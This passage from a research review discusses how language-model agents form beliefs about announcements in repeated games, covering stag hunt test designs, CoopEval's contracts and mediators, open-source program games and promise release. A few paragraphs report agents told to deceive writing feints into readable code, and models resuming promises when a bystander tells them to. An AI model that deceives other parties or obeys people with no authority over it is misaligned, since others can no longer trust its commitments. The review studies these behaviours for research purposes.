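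Gandhi and colleagues found a similar result in games where an opponent's message might be untrue. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 chose the best response in all 50 trials when worked examples in the prompt included a step for forming beliefs, but in only 33 of 50 without that step. The examples may have both prompted the model to form a belief and taught it how to use one.

Asking a player for its beliefs can affect what it does next. Experimenters can avoid this with language models, though not with people, because an agent's memory of the game is text. They can make two copies of the same context, ask the model for its credences in one and have it choose an action in the other. The stated credences may still not be what drives the action.

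Two studies use probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal state, instead of relying on the model's own statements. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's beliefs about its opponent's strategy with its actions in repeated games. The model often failed to choose the best response to the belief the probe found. It was much less likely to choose the best response when that action was labelled "B" than when it was labelled "A", even if its belief clearly favoured that action. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced the bias but did not remove it.

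A bias like this would look like distrust in an experiment that infers credences from choices, whenever stag was option B. Swapping the labels in half the games would reveal the bias.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found a closer link between beliefs and actions. In most of its games, the more strongly the probe showed that a model had identified its opponent, the more likely the model was to choose the best action. Against the copying strategy Tit for Tat, the model learned to cooperate when it had identified the strategy, but it misidentified its opponent in almost half of the rounds. The model tended to defect against a player that moved at random and against Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again.

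The link was weaker when defection was the best action, because the model already preferred to defect when it was unsure. This resembles a default action that the model moves away from as it learns about its opponent. There was no link in the early rounds against Grim, before anyone had defected or the model had tried anything that might reveal who it was playing. Those rounds are most like Round 0, so a built-in belief may be especially hard to infer from a first move.

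Both studies concern beliefs about an opponent's strategy, and a model might handle beliefs about announcements differently. Also, as Lorè and colleagues point out, finding information in a network with a probe does not establish that the network uses it to choose its output.

### Changing the partner or the history

Replacing a partner in the middle of a game tests what an agent has learned. Suppose a speaker has broken several announcements, and a newcomer takes its place and announces "stag". If the agent trusts the newcomer as much as it trusted speakers in Round 0, its distrust was specific to the old partner. If it distrusts the newcomer too, it has drawn a more general lesson about announcements. If its behaviour never changed, even towards the old partner, it either did not learn from the broken announcements or did not act on what it learned. Vanberg also switched partners in his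 experiment with people, but he was studying why people keep promises, not how listeners judge those promises.

Experimenters can also vary the partner's name and the model behind it separately. Replacing a Claude agent with a Llama agent under the same name would test whether the other agents notice the change in behaviour. Giving the same Claude agent a new name would test whether they carry their expectations over to the new name.

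A made-up history offers more control than real play because experimenters can give every model the same record of kept and broken announcements. Deleting part of this history is more useful than deleting all of it, which only recreates the Round 0 prompt. If an agent's distrust disappears when experimenters remove its partners' past choices, but not when they remove its own, the distrust probably came from the partners' behaviour and not from a habit of repeating its own choices.

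Madmoun and Lahlou tested a related kind of supplied experience. Some groups played a series of shorter games before the ten-round public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson based on the records, and the software added it to later prompts. These groups earned an average of 154 tokens in the final game, while groups that had played no earlier games averaged 212. When the software replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average was 251.

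Text about earlier games can therefore change how agents play later ones, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Madmoun and Lahlou do not explain why groups given bland advice did better than groups given none. In their separate experiment on communication, groups that played what seems to be the same game without messages earned only 184.

The lessons also affected opening moves. A DeepSeek agent cited "lessons from previous stages" as its reason for defecting in the first round of the final game. Round 0 shows a built-in reading only if the context contains nothing from earlier games.

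### Looking for the source of the reading

A statistical model fitted to an agent's choices can estimate both the agent's initial reading and its learning. *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) presents such a model for S#, a game-playing algorithm that can send cheap talk and switches between a set of strategies. The model starts with a probability for each of S#'s possible internal states and updates these probabilities in every round, first after the messages and again after the actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted S#'s actions with about 89% accuracy.

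The separate updates make it possible to distinguish how an agent responds to words from how it responds to outcomes. Mathema and colleagues could work out most of the necessary probabilities from the design of S#. With a language model, researchers would have to estimate them from its behaviour. A simple version for the four-player stag hunt is

P(stag) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = *λ*(10*q*³ − 3) + *δ*

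Here 10*q*³ − 3 is the expected advantage of stag over hare, *λ* measures how strongly the agent responds to it, and *δ* is the agent's default bias towards stag. The credence *q* starts at a built-in value and changes with each kept or broken announcement.

Choices in Round 0 cannot separate credence from the default pull if the payoffs never change. With *λ* = 1, an agent with *q* = 0.8 and no default pull has the same *x* as an agent with *q* = 0.6 and a default pull of 2.96. Both have *x* = 2.12 and hunt stag 89% of the time. Raising the payoff for a successful hunt from 10 to 15 separates them because it adds 5*q*³ to *x*, which is 2.56 for the first agent and 1.08 for the second. Changing only the payoff for hare would not separate them, because it would change *x* by the same amount for both.

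Researchers can investigate which part of training produced a reading by giving the same game and announcements to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to the version later trained to follow instructions. If the two respond alike, the reading probably comes from the base model's training text. If only the later version follows announcements, the additional training probably made the difference, perhaps by teaching the model to do what it reads. A base model may not treat the prompt as a game to play, so researchers should first check that it chooses correctly when one action is dominant.

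Researchers can also intervene on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Lorè and colleagues gave Qwen and Falcon 150 prompts without messages and added the direction that separated friendly from selfish messages to the models' activations. From about layer 18 onward, adding this direction pushed both models towards action A more than adding a random direction of the same size did.

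Comparing two games could show whether such a direction represents an expectation about the partner or just a leaning towards the letter A. An agent that expects its partner to choose A should choose A in a two-player stag hunt but B in Snowdrift. Adding a direction that represents this expectation should therefore push the agent towards A in the stag hunt and B in Snowdrift, while adding one that represents only a leaning towards A should push it towards A in both. Running the test in Round 0 would show whether training alone had produced the expectation.

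### A combined test in the stag hunt

The four-player stag hunt can combine several of these designs. One agent runs on a language model, and the experimenters write the other three players' announcements and earlier actions. The agent chooses once, in what the prompt describes as the final round. In some versions, it first sees a record of four earlier rounds. Some models tend to alternate between stag and hare, so half of these records show the agent hunting stag in the fourth round and half show it hunting hare.

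The next table shows what four kinds of selfish agent would do. The agent with a fixed reading always puts the chance that a speaker will keep an announcement at 0.8. The learner starts at 0.5 whatever a speaker announces, as if it had seen that speaker keep one announcement and break one, and then tallies how many each speaker keeps and breaks. The agent that revises its reading also keeps tallies but starts at 0.8, like the tentative listener described earlier. The agent with a default action always hunts stag. Without messages or history, the first three agents put the chance that each other player will hunt stag at 0.5.

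| What the agent sees | Fixed reading | Learned strategy | Revised reading | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history and no messages | Hare | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| No history, three announcements of "stag" | Stag | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| No history, two of "stag" and one of "hare" | Hare | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| Everyone kept their word for four rounds, three of "stag" | Stag | Stag | Stag | Stag |
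| One speaker broke its word four times, three of "stag" | Stag | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| A newcomer replaces that speaker, three of "stag" | Stag | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| Everyone kept their word for four rounds, two of "stag" and one of "hare" | Hare | Hare | Hare | Stag |

For example, after one speaker has broken its word four times, the learner puts the chance that this speaker will keep its word at 1/6, and the chance for each of the others at 5/6. The chance that they all hunt stag is then 0.12, below the 0.3 the learner needs to hunt stag itself. When a newcomer replaces the liar, the chance rises to 0.35 and the learner hunts stag. If it kept one tally for all speakers, it would put the chance at 0.27 and hunt hare, so its choice after the replacement shows whether distrust of a liar spreads to other players.

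The last case, in which one speaker announces "hare", separates two kinds of learning. An agent that has learned to believe announcements hunts hare, while an agent that has learned only that these players always hunt stag still hunts stag.

Existing experiments cover only part of the table. In El Mir and colleagues' games, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted stag in Round 0 and switched to hare after the first lie, which fits a reading revised during play. Llama and Qwen mostly kept hunting stag, which fits either a fixed reading or a default of hunting stag. Madmoun and Lahlou ran the same four models in the same game without messages and recorded no cooperation. If they counted individual choices and not just successful hunts, this result is evidence against a stag default in Llama and Qwen, although the agents in the games without messages also received different instructions.

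The full test would take only 6,300 calls to a model. Combining the seven cases with two label orders, three payoffs for stag and three for hare gives 126 prompts, and each would be run 50 times. By comparison, Shi and colleagues estimate that their experiment took about 504,000 calls and cost about $1,685.

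## What changes when an announcement is binding or its meaning is stated?

In the stag hunt test just described, as in the earlier experiments, a speaker can announce one action and take another, so the listener has to judge whether she will do what she said. A commitment in Schelling's sense gives him a different reason to believe her. She can remove her other options, for instance by having software carry out the action she announced, or attach a penalty to them large enough that she no longer wants them, as the house buyer did with his bet.

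### The smallest fine that works

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models on a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose that both players announce cooperation, and that anyone who then defects pays a fine *f*. Each player's payoffs become:

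| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 − *f* | 1 − *f* |

Without a fine, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. A fine of 1 is therefore the smallest that makes cooperation a best response, and any larger fine makes it the dominant action. If the enforcer catches only one breach in four, the fine has to be at least 4.

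A fine that is too small to remove the incentive to defect can still change the game. In the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, defecting gained a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector, so a fine would have to be at least 2 to remove the gain in both cases. With a fine of 1.5, a player would still do better by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 rather than 3) but would do better by cooperating with a defector (0 rather than −0.5), which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game like Snowdrift.

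If the fine is large enough, the listener doesn't need to judge the speaker's honesty, but must believe that someone will collect the fine and that the speaker understands it and minds paying it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) makes the same point about commitments in general, and adds that legal contracts don't cover every case and cost money to enforce. A fine also can't help when an agent is unable to do what it promised, the problem *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies.

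### One-sided and mutual commitments

The fine in this example applies to both players. If each could decide separately whether to make a binding announcement, neither would. If only one player binds herself to cooperate, her partner defects, so she gets 0 and he gets 3. If both bind themselves they get 2 each, and if neither does they get 1 each. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so the players face the same problem when deciding whether to bind themselves.

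A mutual agreement avoids this risk. If the fine applies only when both players have signed, a player who signs gets 2 if her partner also signs and 1 if he doesn't. Refusing gives her 1 either way, so she can't lose by signing. Tewolde and colleagues left both cheap talk and one-sided commitment out of their comparison because defection stays dominant under either.

One-sided commitment has more effect in a stag hunt. In Aumann's version, a listener who knows that the speaker must hunt stag gets 9 from joining her and 8 from hunting hare, so Aumann's objection no longer applies. In the four-player version that El Mir and colleagues used, one binding announcement of "stag" still leaves two other players who might not keep their word. To choose stag, an agent then needs a credence of about 0.55 that each of them will hunt stag, down from 0.67 for each of three players when no announcement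 is binding.

### How CoopEval compared the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every model played against every combination of the others in four games, three times each. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

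| Game | What the players choose | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Most a player gains by leaving full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Public goods | Three players each keep a point or put it in a pot that grows by half | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5; both get the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the dearer | 2 | 5 | 1 |
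| Trust game | An investor decides whether to invest more while the partner decides whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The value in the last column, which follows from the payoffs, is also the smallest penalty that keeps full cooperation stable. It is 20 times as large in the trust game as in the public goods game.

Under the contract mechanism, each agent first proposed a payment for each action. For example, a proposal might require anyone who defects to pay 3 points to the other players. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the software picked the winner, breaking ties at random. The winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it. The payments moved points between players without creating any.

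A mediator is a published rule that acts for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then never leaves a player worse off than acting for herself. The agents proposed and voted on mediators just as they did with contracts.

The other two mechanisms do not bind the players. Under repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, each agent met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. In a longer version, each agent also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

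In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in an equilibrium that holds at every stage of the game, except the short version of reputation, which can do so only in a weaker kind of equilibrium. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, since an agent that expects the others to reject a contract has no reason to sign it.

### How much cooperation each one produced

The next table shows the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, rescaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates.

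| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

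In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages equal the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, they measure only how often the investor invested, because sharing moves money between the players without adding any.

Most of the contracts' lead comes from the public goods game, where 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. Repetition did better in the trust game, perhaps because a contract there has to transfer at least 10 points. For most models, only 50% to 67% of the contracts proposed in that game would have made cooperation stable, compared with 83% for Claude.

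The models usually accepted binding terms. The players unanimously approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time, except for contracts in the trust game and mediators in the public goods game. When a contract won, all the players signed it at an even higher rate. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were less consistent about delegating to mediators. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice and still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

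The models' written reasoning also changed. In the repeated and reputation games, they often considered whether they could trust a partner or influence its later behaviour, but they hardly mentioned either under contracts and mediators. Uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. This reasoning is imperfect evidence, and GPT-5.2 classified it, but the pattern is what one would expect if enforceable terms had replaced trust.

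When Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of a further round in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when that chance was lower. Incentives don't easily explain this, because an agent that cooperates to protect its reputation should cooperate more when another round is more likely.

Binding terms did not protect every model from loss. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Since 88% of all choices were cooperative, it can only have fallen so low by transferring points to other players. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than full cooperation yields. Claude's result varied widely over the three runs, so the size of its loss is uncertain, but agents can evidently agree to contracts that leave them worse off. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models spread,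 average payoffs under contracts, mediators and repetition all rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level.

Contracts were least useful where the players mainly needed reassurance. In a two-player stag hunt, the average payoff was 4.33 out of 5 with contracts, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism and at least 4.7 with each of the other mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen each earned only 3.53 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

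In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde gives the opposite explanation for the good results in the other games: a contract states plainly how the incentives have changed, whereas a record of past play needs interpretation. He also cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. The reputation mechanism might work better, for example, if agents could agree on how to interpret a partner's record.

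No agent in CoopEval made an announcement. A contract that charges 3 points for defection makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting, regardless of what anyone has said. The results therefore show that these models respond to enforceable payments, but not whether they would treat an announcement differently if merely told it was binding.

### Programs that other players can read

An agent can also make its intentions credible by letting a program decide for it and showing the other player the code. Game theorists call this an open-source game. The players are in a program equilibrium when neither can do better by submitting a different program.

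*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains how this makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is equivalent to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and with CoopEval's payoffs each player gets 2. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets 1, because the other program defects too. The commitment is conditional, like a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but it works without a fine.

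Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is difficult in general. A program could cooperate only with an exact copy of its own text, but then an extra space would end cooperation. Other programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read a policy and judge how it will behave. The agent then has to interpret code correctly, just as it previously had to interpret a promise.

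Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of them. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying only on words such as "cooperator". Mistral Small was correct for 40% when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned first. Programs that involved chance were harder to classify.

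To choose a good action, an agent has to answer this question correctly and also predict how the program would respond to a defection. For example, a program that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move both cooperate with a cooperator. Defecting scores higher than cooperating against the first program, but over many rounds it usually doesn't against the second.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents running on Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Before each match, an agent could study the code its opponent had used in the previous one. Its new program then received the opponent's new code as input and could adapt to it. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins. When a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, they gain 1 point and the other player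 loses 2.

Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, including through the way their code looked. Only the deceptive agents wrote feints into their programs. They also made the most attempts at exploitation, but did not score much better than their opponents. Readable code did not prevent deception, though it may have limited how much agents gained from it. The study used one model and ten runs per pairing, so it is too early to say whether this holds for other models.

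Reading a program is worthwhile only if that program makes the decision. *Conditional Recall* points out that the approach has problems if the other player cannot inspect all of the code, or if the code's owner can change it after the inspection. An agent that runs on a language model is also harder to inspect, because its weights do not state a policy that anyone can read line by line. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the model wrote a short Python program, which then played without the model.

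### Telling agents what an announcement means

Contracts and programs change what agents can gain or do. Experimenters could also keep the game the same and change only what they tell agents about its announcements. El Mir and colleagues described messages as non-binding, and so did Lorè and colleagues, but neither group compared this with another description of the same messages. The prompts in *When Agents Lie* contain nothing about whether announcements are binding. Shi and colleagues leave for future work both penalising broken announcements and giving agents explicit instructions about what announcements mean.

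An instruction can be false, so experiments should vary what agents are told separately from what the software enforces. A simple design would tell some agents that announcements are binding and others that they are not, and enforce announcements in only some of the games in each group. Suppose the other three players in the four-player stag hunt announce "stag". A selfish agent that believes these announcements are binding is certain that all three will hunt stag, so it expects a payoff of 10 from stag and 3 from hare. If it still hunts hare, it either did not believe the instruction or did not act on it.

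The same design could help explain the mismatch in mixed groups. If two models respond differently to an unexplained announcement but alike once both are told what it means, they probably differed in how they interpreted announcements. If they still respond differently, different default actions are a better explanation. The test needs a game without a dominant action, which rules out the Diner's Dilemma.

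Real enforcement would also change what agents announce. In El Farol, where at most two of the five players can enjoy the bar, binding announcements made in turn would favour the early speakers. The first two should announce "go" and would get 10 each. The others would then do best to stay at home and get nothing, because a third visitor would get −5. Binding announcements would prevent overcrowding, but they could widen the gap between agents' payoffs.

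Any such test must keep the rest of the prompt the same, because wording alone can greatly change behaviour. In CoopEval's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected when there was no mechanism. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model 490 prisoner's dilemmas written as realistic stories, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, and it cooperated in 75% of them.

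Cobben and colleagues also tried five changes to their scenarios, including communication and commitment devices. The changes improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. This roughly agrees with CoopEval, where mediators came second to contracts.

### Private intentions and public obligations

Computer scientists argued about what an agent's message should mean long before language models existed. The standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined messages by the sender's mental state. An agent that informs another of something is supposed to believe it, and one that promises an action is supposed to intend it. Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that outsiders cannot check what an agent believes or intends. He proposed to define a message by the public commitment it creates, which anybody with a record of the conversation can compare with what the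 agent later does. (He used "commitment" for an obligation, whether or not breaking it costs anything.)

Language models make Singh's objection more pressing, because even a private plan like those in *When Agents Lie* is only more text from the same model. By contrast, anyone can see from the record that an agent announced "stag" and then hunted hare.

An announcement with a publicly defined meaning is still cheap talk if nothing happens to an agent that breaks its obligation, so the definition alone does not protect the listener. It does let both sides know what would count as a breach, and nobody could apply a fine without knowing that. The definition would have to specify who owes what to whom, by when, and who may cancel the obligation.

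Models do not reliably judge who can cancel or reinstate a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in a simulated workplace where people told an agent to drop a promise or resume it. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a cancelled promise when a bystander told them to.

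Giving the models a rule about who may release a promise corrected their habit of deferring to the wrong person. A record of the promise's current status also helped, and the agents could keep it themselves. The study used an artificial workplace with scripted replies, and the promises were about tasks, not moves in a game. But the result is direct evidence that explicitly stating what a promise means can change how a model treats it.
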